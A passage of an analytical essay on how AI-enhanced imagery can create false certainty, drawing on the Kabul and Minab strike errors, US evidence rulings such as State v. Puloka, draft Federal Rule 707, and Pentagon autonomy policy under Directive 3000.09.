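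Genuine pictures can be misread in this way. Better pictures would not easily have fixed the problem, because even a clear view of a closed container doesn't show what is inside. A sharper picture might have revealed the child sooner, but the central mistake was misinterpreting the scene.

The military remained confident well after the strike. Officials pointed to a second explosion as evidence that the car had held a bomb, and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous". On 17 September, US Central Command admitted that the strike had been a tragic mistake. By then journalists had spoken to Ahmadi's relatives and colleagues and retraced his day, partly with security-camera footage from his office.

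### Minab, 2026: an old record of a changed building

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts range up to at least 175. The Pentagon has investigated but had not released its findings by 26 November, so the evidence differs in quality from that on Uruzgan and Kabul.

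#### What the UN mission found

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran published the only full set of official findings in September. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and ruled out both a stray missile and damage from an attack on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack.

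The United States could have intended to hit the building without knowing that it was a school. In the passages Anzalone (2026) quotes in *UN Report*, the mission attributes a mental element of "recklessness" to the United States. It also cites civil society organisations that considered failures in target verification, including outdated intelligence, the most likely explanation. Their assessment is weaker than a finding based on the targeting file, which the mission does not appear to have had.

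#### What officials told the press

The more detailed account comes from anonymous officials. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported preliminary findings that the building had once been part of the neighbouring Iranian base, and that officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Intercept (2026) reported a similar account from two officials, one of whom called the strike a "targeting error". The two reports appeared on the same day and may share some sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent investigations would be.

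Later reports describe missed chances to catch the error. According to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the systems involved did not share data. In a report carried by KEYT, sources told CNN that senior commanders, for "expediency", bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the alerts were embedded in the platform that staff used to develop targets.

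These two accounts are compatible. Nobody could learn from a general warning about an old record that a naval building had become a school, but they might have learned it from the 2019 note. Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that nobody had discussed this target or cross-checked it with Israel's military beforehand.

If CNN's sources are right, the Minab case suggests that labels such as "sharpened by software" may not make people more cautious. The system seems to have displayed a much more alarming warning, that data was years out of date, and people in a hurry went ahead despite it.

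#### Was AI to blame?

Accounts conflict over whether AI contributed to the error. The attack relied on the Maven Smart System, targeting software that helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. O'Connor cites media reports that blame over-reliance on AI, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. But investigators examined AI's possible role, and officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, according to the Oman Observer's version of *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026) much the same in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

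Even if no model chose the school, the speed that AI makes possible may have left less time to check old records. None of these accounts mentions image enhancement, and it would not explain the error, because even a sharp picture taken when the building was part of the base would have correctly shown a military building.

#### The denials

President Trump first blamed Iran. He later said he wasn't certain who was responsible and would accept the Pentagon's result, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. After the UN report, a White House spokesperson said only the Iranian regime had committed war crimes in the conflict, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither statement, as the Associated Press quotes it, addresses what the military knew about the building.

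### What is public about military use of enhancement

No public investigation or press report seems to have traced a strike to generative enhancement. The fabricated satellite pictures that circulated during the Iran war are a separate problem, because they did not start from a recording of the scene they supposedly showed.

Public information about military image enhancement is mostly research and marketing. In 2018, the US Army Research Laboratory announced a neural network that turns a thermal picture of a face into a visible-light portrait. Its purposes included matching faces seen in the dark against watch lists of ordinary photographs and letting people make the comparison by eye. A thermal camera doesn't record eyebrow colour, so the network has to fill in such details from what it learned in training. The announcement did not establish that soldiers had used the tool to identify anyone.

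Airbus and Vantor advertise their sharpened satellite pictures for analysis, but a sales page can't show that anyone used one in a targeting file.

The public descriptions of Maven don't fill the gap. According to the *Times* report in the Oman Observer, Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Such advice about where to look is closer to the decision aids in the aircraft experiments than to a tool that redraws a building in an image.

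The lack of a known case offers limited reassurance. The public would learn of one only if the military investigated the strike and kept both the original and the enhanced picture, an investigator compared them, and someone released or leaked the result. The last step alone can take a long time. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the Minab findings in July. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold them until after the midterm elections. The findings were still secret more than three weeks after the elections on 3 November.

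Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that enhancement has contributed to at least one wrongful strike, and that the public would have heard about it by now only one time in ten. After hearing nothing, the probability should be

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.90}{0.20 \times 0.90 + 0.80} \approx 0.18$$

The silence has lowered the estimate by less than two percentage points. If nine in ten of the military's errors of this kind became public, the estimate would fall to about 2%. The same calculation gives no reason to raise it above 20%, so secrecy can't be treated as evidence that such a strike has happened.

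### Certainty with and without false detail

In the Kirk and Pretti cases, people clearly accepted false detail as part of the scene. A sheriff's office assumed that a sharper picture contained more real information, and a senator's staff mistook a redrawn frame for a photograph. In the Grove case, people believed a false name that came with an invented face, but it is unclear how much the face contributed to that belief. Three cases can't show how often this happens, especially as fact-checkers look for the pictures that spread furthest and have the most visible errors. They would miss a subtle error in a picture that only a few detectives saw.

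The strikes show that people can become certain enough to kill even when the imagery contains no false detail. The crew over Uruzgan discounted a report of a child, the analysts in Kabul read ordinary errands as preparations, and at Minab an old record apparently outweighed a warning about its age. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". Banning generative enhancement would not solve that problem. If a future strike hits the wrong target, the presence of an enhanced picture in the file would not by itself be evidence against enhancement.

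The groups also differ in how people discovered the errors. Anyone with an internet connection could compare the FBI's picture with the sheriff's, or find the moment in the Pretti video, and the corrections came within days. The public could not see the drone video while the strikes were under way. In Uruzgan, the error first became apparent when women were seen among the survivors. In Kabul, the first correction came from relatives and reporters.

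Official investigators could go back to the recording, which is how Said's team established that a child had been visible two minutes before the strike in Kabul. If a drone sharpened its video on board and stored only the sharpened version, investigators could not find a child whom the software had smoothed away.

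## Court rulings and rules of evidence

When a picture is offered at trial, the opposing lawyer has every reason to look for mistakes in it, and the judge can keep it from the jury. The sheriff's post about the Kirk suspect faced neither check. How well these checks work depends partly on which rule the lawyer invokes. American courts have several such rules, most of them decades older than generative enhancement.

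### The American tests

Authentication is the easiest test to pass. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, the side offering a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the video is what that side says it is, even if the judge isn't convinced. For a video of a street fight, a witness who recognises the street and remembers the fight will usually be enough. When nobody saw the event, a court can still admit the recording as a "silent witness" if the process that produced it is trustworthy. Criminal Legal News advises defence lawyers to argue that generative enhancement fails this condition, because most of what the jury sees is a prediction.

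The rules on originals and copies are less useful to a lawyer objecting to enhanced video than they look. Rule 1003 admits a duplicate unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or admitting the copy would be unfair, and Rule 1001 defines a duplicate as one that accurately reproduces the original. If the lawyer objects that the enhanced video is an improper copy, the other side can easily reply that the original file is in court too. Criminal Legal News recommends arguing instead that the enhanced version is a reconstruction, not a duplicate. The side offering it then has to show that the reconstruction is reliable.

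Judges assess reliability in one of two ways. Some states still follow *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision about an early lie detector, which requires a new scientific technique to be generally accepted in its field. Federal courts and most states follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), under which the judge considers whether the technique can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely experts accept it. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to be based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied.

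The choice between *Daubert* and *Frye* can matter for a new tool. Under *Daubert*, a judge could admit a tool that few examiners use yet if it had excellent test results, whereas under *Frye* those results would help only once the field had accepted them. Criminal Legal News argues that video enlargement sold to consumers does badly on every *Daubert* factor and that its error rate in forensic work is unknown. For number plates, a judge could take the 2025 tests on real Brazilian footage as showing an error rate of about 70% for whole plates after enhancement, but only for similar cameras and distances.

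Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. The word "substantially" favours admission. This rule comes closest to addressing manufactured certainty, because the judge has to consider the picture's effect on jurors as well as the quality of the tool. Judges mostly have to guess at that effect, since nobody seems to have tested AI-enhanced video on mock juries.

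### Zooming in at the Rittenhouse trial

The argument drew national attention in November 2021, when it was made about a much simpler kind of processing. Kyle Rittenhouse was on trial in Kenosha, Wisconsin, for shooting three men, two of them fatally, during unrest the year before. The prosecutor wanted to enlarge a video on an iPad by pinching the screen. The defence objected that Apple's software used artificial intelligence to create an estimate of what was happening.

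The claim that zooming would alter the picture had little basis, since ordinary zooming is only interpolation. But the judge, Bruce Schroeder, put the burden on the prosecution to show that it would not, and gave it only a short break to find someone who could explain. The prosecutor went ahead without the zoom.

A specialist from the state crime laboratory later enlarged stills from a drone video with forensic software, and the judge let the jury see them. The prosecution said one showed Rittenhouse pointing his rifle at a man before the first shooting, while the defence said it was too blurred to show this. The jury acquitted Rittenhouse.

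Schroeder was right to want an explanation from the side offering the enlarged picture, but nobody in the courtroom could tell him whether the enlargement was harmless. Courts would do better to ask whether the new pixels depend on anything besides the recording, because treating every added pixel as an invention would require them to exclude most video shown on a large screen.

### *State v. Puloka*

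In September 2021, Joshua Puloka shot and killed a man he was fighting and two bystanders at a bar in Des Moines, Washington. He said he had tried to calm the situation and fired in self-defence. A witness had filmed about ten seconds on an iPhone and shared the video on Snapchat. Puloka's lawyers hired Brian Racherbaeumer, who used AI on seven videos, according to KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*. The lawyers planned to show the jury at least the ten-second one, which Racherbaeumer had run through Topaz Video AI, a program popular with film-makers, and then Adobe Premiere Pro.

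#### What the experts said

Racherbaeumer had worked with video since 1993 but acknowledged having no forensic training, according to CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka*. He testified that Topaz added sharpness and smoother edges to a fuzzy, blocky picture. He did not know what videos the developers had trained it on or whether it used generative AI, and he agreed that its algorithms were opaque and proprietary.

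The state called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst. About half of his 300 court appearances in the previous decade had been for the defence, which made it hard to dismiss him as biased toward the prosecution. He testified that each enhanced frame had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original, a scaling factor of 4 in each dimension.

The ratio of sixteen output pixels to every recorded one proves little by itself. Bicubic interpolation at the same factor produces the same ratio, and Fredericks named bicubic among the methods that analysts have accepted for decades. But other examiners can reproduce a bicubic enlargement, whereas Fredericks said that no forensic video expert knew or had reviewed the method Topaz used.

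Fredericks's comparison of the two videos was stronger evidence. Objects changed shape and colour in the enhanced version, and the tool had both added and removed information, including some about compression. A compressed video stores a few frames in full and builds the rest by copying and adjusting parts of other frames, sometimes later ones. An analyst who knows which frames are which can judge whether a movement was recorded at that moment or carried over from another frame. Fredericks said nobody could make that judgment after the enhancement.

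The defence called such criticisms exaggerated and said the enhanced video faithfully depicted the original. Neither side could check the enhanced video against the fight itself. Fredericks could compare it only with the original recording, so his testimony showed that Topaz had altered the recording but did not establish that it had drawn any particular hand or gun incorrectly. That was enough for the ruling, because the defence had to show that the method was acceptable.

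#### Why the judge excluded the video

Judge Leroy McCullough ruled on 29 March 2024. Washington follows *Frye*, so the main issue was whose acceptance of the tool counted. According to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*, the defence argued that video producers generally accept Topaz. McCullough held that the relevant community was forensic video analysts. He found that they had not peer-reviewed the tool, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it.

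The choice of forensic analysts over film-makers all but decided the case, and it was sensible. Film-makers accept a tool because its results look good, which doesn't show that the results are accurate. But the court could also have turned to researchers who study image restoration. They test such tools against known scenes, so they would have been better placed to say how often one gets things wrong. Their evidence would hardly have helped the defence, but they might accept a well-tested tool years before forensic analysts adopt it.

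McCullough also excluded the video under Washington's versions of Rules 702 and 403. He found that the process was not reliable enough to help the jury and its output "does not show with integrity what actually happened". According to Greenberg Traurig and other accounts, he worried that the video would confuse the issues and muddle the eyewitness testimony, and that it could lead to a "trial within a trial" about how the software worked.

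If forensic analysts test and adopt a generative tool, a later judge could find general acceptance under *Frye*, although the concern about misleading jurors would remain. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* suggests two other ways a case might be decided differently. The side offering the video might find an expert who can explain the tool, which would remove a weakness in Puloka's case, or there might be no usable original to rely on instead. A judge should be more cautious when the original is too poor to use, because the less it shows, the more of the enhanced version comes from the network's prior.

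A trial court's ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same county. *Puloka* has influence mainly because few judges have faced the question. Criminal Legal News reported that no appellate court had reversed the ruling and that no published US decision had approved generative enhancement as trial evidence. Topaz Labs, which stood to gain from a different result, also strongly recommends against using its AI for forensic or legal purposes.

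### What exclusion costs a defendant

In *Puloka* the defendant sought to use enhanced video, whereas most warnings about such video concern its use by prosecutors. The court excluded it. The jury saw the original video and other evidence, and convicted him in May 2024. In June the court sentenced him to life without parole.

No one can know whether the enhanced video would have changed the verdict. Puloka still had video evidence after the exclusion. According to CaseBriefsCo, his other expert could base his testimony on the original, and Puloka could still use ordinary brightness changes and interpolation. But a version that made real movements easier to follow might have helped both the jurors and Puloka.

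The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Rock v. Arkansas* (1987). Vickie Rock, accused of killing her husband, remembered under hypnosis that her finger had not been on the trigger. Arkansas barred all testimony refreshed by hypnosis because people under hypnosis can fill gaps in memory with invented detail, and afterwards they can be very confident of true and false memories alike. The Court held that a blanket ban violated Rock's right to testify, because such testimony might be reliable in a particular case.

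*Rock* concerned a defendant's own testimony, which has special protection, so it does not entitle anyone to show an AI-enhanced video. It does suggest that a court should be careful about banning a whole category of defence evidence without examining the particular item offered. McCullough's ruling is easier to defend because he examined the evidence before him at a hearing with experts from both sides.

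A more modest use of enhanced images could suit defendants better. The prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the defence often needs only to show that another account is possible. An expert could show the jury two sharp pictures, one in which the dead man holds a gun and one in which he holds a phone, and explain that both fit the recording equally well. The pictures would illustrate how little the recording can establish, not what he held. Federal Rule of Evidence 107, in force since December 2024, allows such illustrative aids, which are not evidence and normally stay out of the jury room. A judge might still refuse to allow the pictures because jurors could remember the gun and forget the explanation.

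### Later rulings on other AI video

Two appellate decisions reported in October 2026 concern AI and video without involving enhancement. Both bear on how judges might treat it.

In *State v. Amyda*, the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a conviction for sexual abuse that rested partly on a video somebody had sent to the victim. The police never found the device that recorded it. The defendant argued that the video might be a deepfake but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated it (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*). The victim recognised her bedroom, her clothes and a distinctive tattoo on the man's hand, and the court held that this was enough to authenticate the video.

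The victim's testimony about her room and the tattoo is a reasonable answer to the claim that the whole video is fake, because a forger would have needed to know about both. It works less well for false detail, because a witness authenticates the scene as a whole, and enhancement errors are usually in small parts that nobody remembers. If somebody had sharpened the video first, the victim could still have truthfully recognised her room, but her testimony would not have shown whether a blurred object on the bedside table was really a bottle of pills.

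The other decision came from Arizona, where Gabriel Horcasitas had been sentenced to 10.5 years for killing Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage shooting. At the sentencing, Pelkey's sister played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother spoke to the court. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reports that this is believed to be a first in US courts. On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing because the judge had relied on the video, which was not reliable.

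According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), Pelkey's likeness began by saying that it was a version of him recreated with AI. It also called the video a true representation of who he was, and the video included real footage of him. The trained judge knew the video was made with AI but, in the appeal court's view, still relied on it too much. This is only one case, and an emotional speech is very different from a sharpened number plate, but it suggests that labelling AI imagery may not be enough to keep jurors from relying on it too much.

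### SWGDE's guidance and the draft federal rules

SWGDE's guidance has no legal force of its own but gains some through rulings like *Puloka*, where it was evidence of what forensic analysts accept. Fredericks testified that SWGDE had cautioned against AI enhancement tools in forensic work and had not endorsed them for court. According to Criminal Legal News, SWGDE has published detailed guidance on conventional methods but no standards for generative enhancement.

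Accounts of *Puloka* quote SWGDE's warning about identifying and repeating what machine-learning software did. This warning is narrower than an objection to false detail. A developer could largely solve the problem by recording the software version, the settings and the starting value for the random numbers, so that anyone could produce the same output again. The program could still draw the same non-existent knife every time, so a court needs to know how often the results are right as well as whether they are reproducible.

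#### Draft Rule 707

The federal judiciary has spent three years considering new rules. Its Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules was concerned about a gap in Rule 702, which sets the standard for expert testimony. If the only witness is someone who ran the software without knowing how it works, it is unclear whether the AI's output has to meet that standard.

Draft Rule 707 would close this gap. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the version the committee revised in May. A party offering AI output without an expert would have to show that the output meets the Rule 702 standards if it would count as expert opinion coming from a person. The party would ordinarily need an expert to show this, but in exceptional circumstances other proof could be enough, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. The party would also have to give the other side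 reasonable notice.

The draft's explanatory note gives judges a list of matters to consider, and most of them fit enhancement well:

- whether the training data represent the kind of case at hand
- whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances
- whether its output can be reproduced or audited
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing side have access to it

Under the note, a judge should usually reject an AI process that nobody can explain, unless tests show that it is rarely wrong. This seems a better standard than *Frye*, since a judge would look at the tool's record instead of its general acceptance among experts.

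But draft Rule 707 may not cover an enhanced picture. If a police officer clicks "enhance" on a shop's video and the result is played in court, the prosecutor could argue that the rule does not apply because a video is not an opinion. Generated detail is better seen as an opinion. If a human artist had studied the blur and drawn a pistol there, the court would want to know what qualified the artist to do it. The draft leaves this question open, and the first cases would probably depend on the answer.

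#### A draft rule on deepfakes

The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) to hold in reserve. Under this rule, a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item "in whole or in part" would need to present some evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The definition of generative AI covers systems that create synthetic images from the characteristics of input data, which seems broad enough to include enhancement.

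The judge would decide only whether the item as a whole is authentic. A sharpened street video may accurately show the street, the car and the time of day but misrepresent what one man is holding. Most people would call such a video authentic on balance, but that doesn't help if the case depends on what the man was holding.

#### Where the drafts stand

Neither draft is close to becoming law, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. In May the committee decided not to move ahead with Rule 707, which Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. The committee saw no present need for the deepfake rule. According to Furman, only fifteen judges in a survey of the federal bench had reported dealing with deepfake issues. Lawyers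 for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* notes that the committee scheduled an October symposium on whether either rule is necessary.

Opinion outside the committee is divided. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association commented that AI output is already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom* (2026) also argues that the rules need amending for AI-made evidence, whether or not a party admits that it is AI-made. Fifteen reports of deepfakes is a low number, but little can be inferred from it about enhancement, which judges were not asked to count and may not notice.

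The proposed amendments to Rule 104 are a smaller change but are further along, and are open for comment until 15 February 2027, according to U.S. Courts. They would state in the rule's text that the side offering evidence must generally prove that the facts on which admissibility depends are more likely than not true. This would change little for an enhanced video offered through an expert, because Rule 702 has explicitly required this since 2023.

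### Getting the processing records

These rules don't help a lawyer who doesn't know the picture was enhanced. Some tools leave visible signs, such as waxy skin, tattoos or lettering that change shape between frames, and glasses that blend into the face. But Criminal Legal News warns that lighter processing may leave no obvious trace. It advises lawyers to demand the original file with its metadata, the software version, the settings, any logs, and whatever is known about how the tool was trained and tested.

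Perhaps the most important item on its list is whether the examiner made several attempts and, if so, why the examiner chose this one. If an investigator had unmasked a suspect as many times as Cooper and Farid unmasked one senator, the jury could see from a complete log that the tool had drawn many different men. Prosecutors might also have to hand over the discarded faces, since *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires them to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused.

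If somebody has overwritten the original, no log can replace it, and the defence can't try a conventional enhancement method or look for details that the tool removed. Criminal Legal News suggests asking the court to penalise the loss or exclude the enhanced version. Exclusion seems the right starting point, because the jury would otherwise have nothing to compare the enhanced version with. The Visual Evidence Lab reports that state and federal courts have no clear and consistent guidelines for storing, presenting and using video, so courts can't count on good record-keeping.

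### Farm payments and war crimes

European farm agencies face a similar problem thousands of times a season, when they use satellite data to check whether farmers have done what their subsidies require. EU law requires the agencies to use data from the Sentinel satellites "or other data with at least equivalent value". An agency that wanted to use enhanced images would have to decide what "equivalent value" means.

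An enhanced Sentinel-2 picture may be as good as the original for watching a large wheat field turn green and then brown. If the picture is used to measure a narrow strip of flowers along the field's edge, the fair comparison is with an image from a satellite that can resolve the strip. A sharp picture that puts the strip in the wrong place is less useful than a blurred one that leaves its position uncertain, because the agency might cut a farmer's payment based on the error.

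Pekel and Kayitakire work at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, which has proposed certification for enhanced products. Certification makes more sense here than in a criminal court. The same product covers whole regions, so a thorough test is worth its cost, and the agency would know about typical errors before relying on the pictures. A farmer can also rebut a wrong picture by photographing the field, while someone accused on the basis of ten seconds of video seldom has a comparable way to respond. The certificate would have to name the software version, the type of feature and the region, because a product that passed on cereal fields could still fail on solar farms, and retraining could bring back an old mistake.

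International criminal courts rely less on excluding evidence. Under the Rome Statute, judges of the International Criminal Court weigh the value of evidence against any prejudice to a fair trial. They can admit a satellite picture and decide later how much it proves. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did much the same with American aerial pictures of suspected mass graves. Its 2012 judgment against Zdravko Tolimir relied on such pictures even though the United States had restricted what prosecutors could reveal about how it produced them.

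Investigators had dug at the sites and found bodies, which was good reason to trust those pictures. The precedent is riskier for enhanced images. A court that is used to accepting secrecy about a government's sensors might accept the same secrecy about its software, and then nobody outside that government could find out whether a vehicle beside a grave was in the original recording or added by the software. Unlike American juries, which give only a verdict, professional judges at least give written reasons, so an appeal court can see how much they relied on a picture.

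### Exclude the picture or show it beside the original?

Instead of excluding an enhanced image, a court could show jurors both the original and the enhanced version, with the full processing record and an expert to explain the differences. Jurors could then see that a crisp pistol in the enhanced version corresponds to a few grey pixels in the original. Excluding the enhanced image also does not undo any influence it has already had on the investigation, whereas a court that regularly demanded processing records might encourage the police to keep them.

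The arrangement works only if jurors can disregard the enhanced version, but experiments on advice and on labelled deepfakes suggest that people find this hard. The processing record won't help them much, because it can show which program ran but not which details are false.

A validated tool would allow a better compromise. In tests on similar footage, for example, a program might draw a gun in 90% of the cases where a man held one and in 20% of the cases where he held a phone. A gun would then be $0.90/0.20 = 4.5$ times as likely to appear in the picture if he held a gun than if he held a phone. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now put the probability that he held a gun at about 82%. An expert could tell the jury this without showing the picture. The jurors would get the legitimate help the tool can provide without seeing a vivid pistol that makes the matter look certain.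 However, they might misunderstand the number, and no tool seems to have been tested this way.

Until one has, it seems better for courts to exclude generated detail by default when a party offers it as proof of what happened. The jury loses little, because it still has the original and any conventional enhancement. The default should be easier to overcome when a defendant offers the picture only to show that the recording is ambiguous. It should never apply to ordinary brightening or interpolation just because these also produce new pixels.

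### When the phone adds the detail

This default assumes that an original exists. In March 2023, a Reddit user shrank a picture of the moon to 170 by 170 pixels, blurred it, displayed it on a monitor and photographed the monitor with a Samsung phone. The phone's photo showed crisp craters that were not on the monitor. Samsung explained that its camera software recognises the moon and uses AI to enhance the detail. Google's Pixel 10 Pro, released in 2025, uses a generative model to sharpen pictures taken at very long zoom. Google designed the model not to redraw people, and the phone also saves a version without this step.

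If the phone also saved a second version of the picture, a court can compare the two. Otherwise, the phone's file is the earliest version available, and it probably counts as the original under Rule 1001, even if a neural network generated part of it. Nobody would have to justify the enhancement, because the phone made it automatically. The person who took the picture could honestly testify that it came straight from the camera.

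The draft rules would not handle this well either. A holiday snapshot is not expert opinion, so Rule 707 might never apply. If showing that a phone model is known to generate detail were enough to trigger Rule 901(c), lawyers could demand a hearing over almost any picture taken with that model.

A practical answer is to test the phone. An examiner could photograph known number plates or objects with the same phone model, software version and zoom setting, from the same distance and in similar light. If the phone regularly turns an 8 into a B, the jury should hear about it. The test costs little compared with a murder trial, but it has to happen early, because an automatic update can replace the camera software before the case reaches court.

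## Military doctrine and the law of armed conflict

No opposing lawyer examines an image before an air strike, and no judge can keep it from the commander, so the checks have to come from rules that armed forces apply to themselves, often in a hurry and mostly in secret. These rules specify in detail who must decide and how sure that person must be, but they contain much less about how the image was made.

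### Directive 3000.09 and its replacement

The most quoted American rule is in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

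The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023, but that version may no longer be in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. (The Defense Department now also calls itself the Department of War.) In mid-August the department's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the 2023 version. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion piece published the week of the deadline, treated the update as still to come. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

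The phrase about human judgment could easily remain after a rewrite. NSPM-11 orders faster adoption of AI, but it also requires testing and keeps commanders accountable. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee has proposed putting the phrase into law.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate level" of human judgment is or who determines it. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that under the directive a human has always been "in the loop". This describes the directive poorly, since it sets out how to get approval for weapons that select their own targets. A commentary in War on the Rocks is closer to the wording, pointing out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon and locating human judgment in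 the decision to authorise force before anyone deploys the weapon.

On that reading, the picture matters most early on, because a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon based on a sharpened satellite image may have no later chance to notice that what looked like a launcher was a lorry.

#### What the January strategy changed

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy built on the principle that "speed wins". The strategy changed the priorities of the people who apply Directive 3000.09 and the law of armed conflict, though it did not repeal or name the directive and could not change the law. Under the strategy, staff must eliminate "blockers" in areas that include test and evaluation, and a new board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not found in a statute. The department must also treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

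Directive 3000.09 is policy rather than statute, so the board could apparently waive testing that only the directive requires, though Congress separately requires operational tests for major weapon programmes. There is no public evidence that the board has waived testing for a weapon or an imaging tool.

The memo also calls for giving soldiers the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. This seems aimed at general-purpose models such as chatbots, but many of those now edit pictures too. A new version could make new mistakes, so a tester would need to repeat the test on hundreds of launchers after each release, with only a month to do it.

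The memo requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", which removes suppliers' own restrictions. A warning like the one from Topaz Labs against using its AI for forensic purposes would still be useful information, but the contract could no longer make it binding.

### Careful judgment of a partly invented picture

Suppose enhancement software draws a launch tube on a blurred lorry. A trained operator studies the picture for several minutes, consults a military lawyer and authorises a strike. Nobody rushed the operator, and no machine chose the target. The argument that this should worry us has three steps:

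1. Rules on human judgment govern the decision to use force.
2. A person can make that decision carefully while relying on false detail.
3. A force can therefore comply with the rules even though a network supplied the fact that decided the matter.

The conclusion follows, at least for the phrase on its own. But the directive contains several other duties that already apply to the picture, and complying with them might have caught the launch tube.

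The first obstacle is that the directive covers only functions in weapon systems, including armed drones flown by remote control. Most imagery analysis happens on unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, which the directive excludes. If the same sharpening program ran on an armed drone, an unarmed surveillance drone and an analyst's desktop computer, the directive might cover it only on the armed drone.

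The directive's strictest check, approval by three senior officials before development and again before fielding, applies only to autonomous weapons. If an operator looks at a picture and picks the target, the weapon is at most semi-autonomous, so it is exempt from that check.

For weapons that the directive does cover, the most useful passage requires that the relevant staff be able to see into, audit and explain the technology and the data behind it. A network would have trouble meeting this requirement if nobody at the Pentagon could inspect the images it was trained on. But the directive asks only for an "appropriate" degree of transparency, and its separate list of requirements for the operator's screen covers which actions the operator performs, the system's status, and how to switch functions on and off. A designer could satisfy that list with an indicator reading "enhancement on"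 without marking which parts of the image the network had generated.

The testing duty looks stronger. The directive requires realistic tests to reduce failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement". Testers would probably catch the problem if they included plenty of lorries that resemble launchers. But if they checked only whether the missile went where the operator sent it, they would record a strike on a lorry as a success, because the operator intended to hit that vehicle.

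CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a wider definition, under which the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike would itself count as a weapon system. This would bring tools such as Maven under the directive. Enhancement software would be borderline, since it alters a sensor feed but does not select targets. Agreement on any definition may take time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes the same disagreement over the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

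#### British and NATO policy

The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists three policy formulations on AI targeting among Australia's coalition partners, including the American one. Britain's 2022 policy uses "context-appropriate human involvement", which is no more precise than the American phrase. The detailed British rules, published in 2024 as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, apply to AI across the armed forces, not just in weapons.

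NATO's principles, adopted in 2021, are similarly broad. They commit members to AI applications that are lawful, explainable, traceable and reliable, whether or not the application is part of a weapon. Both policies would therefore cover an enhancement program on a desktop computer, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out, but they are so general that two officers could disagree about whether an unlabelled sharpened picture breaches them.

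### Positive identification

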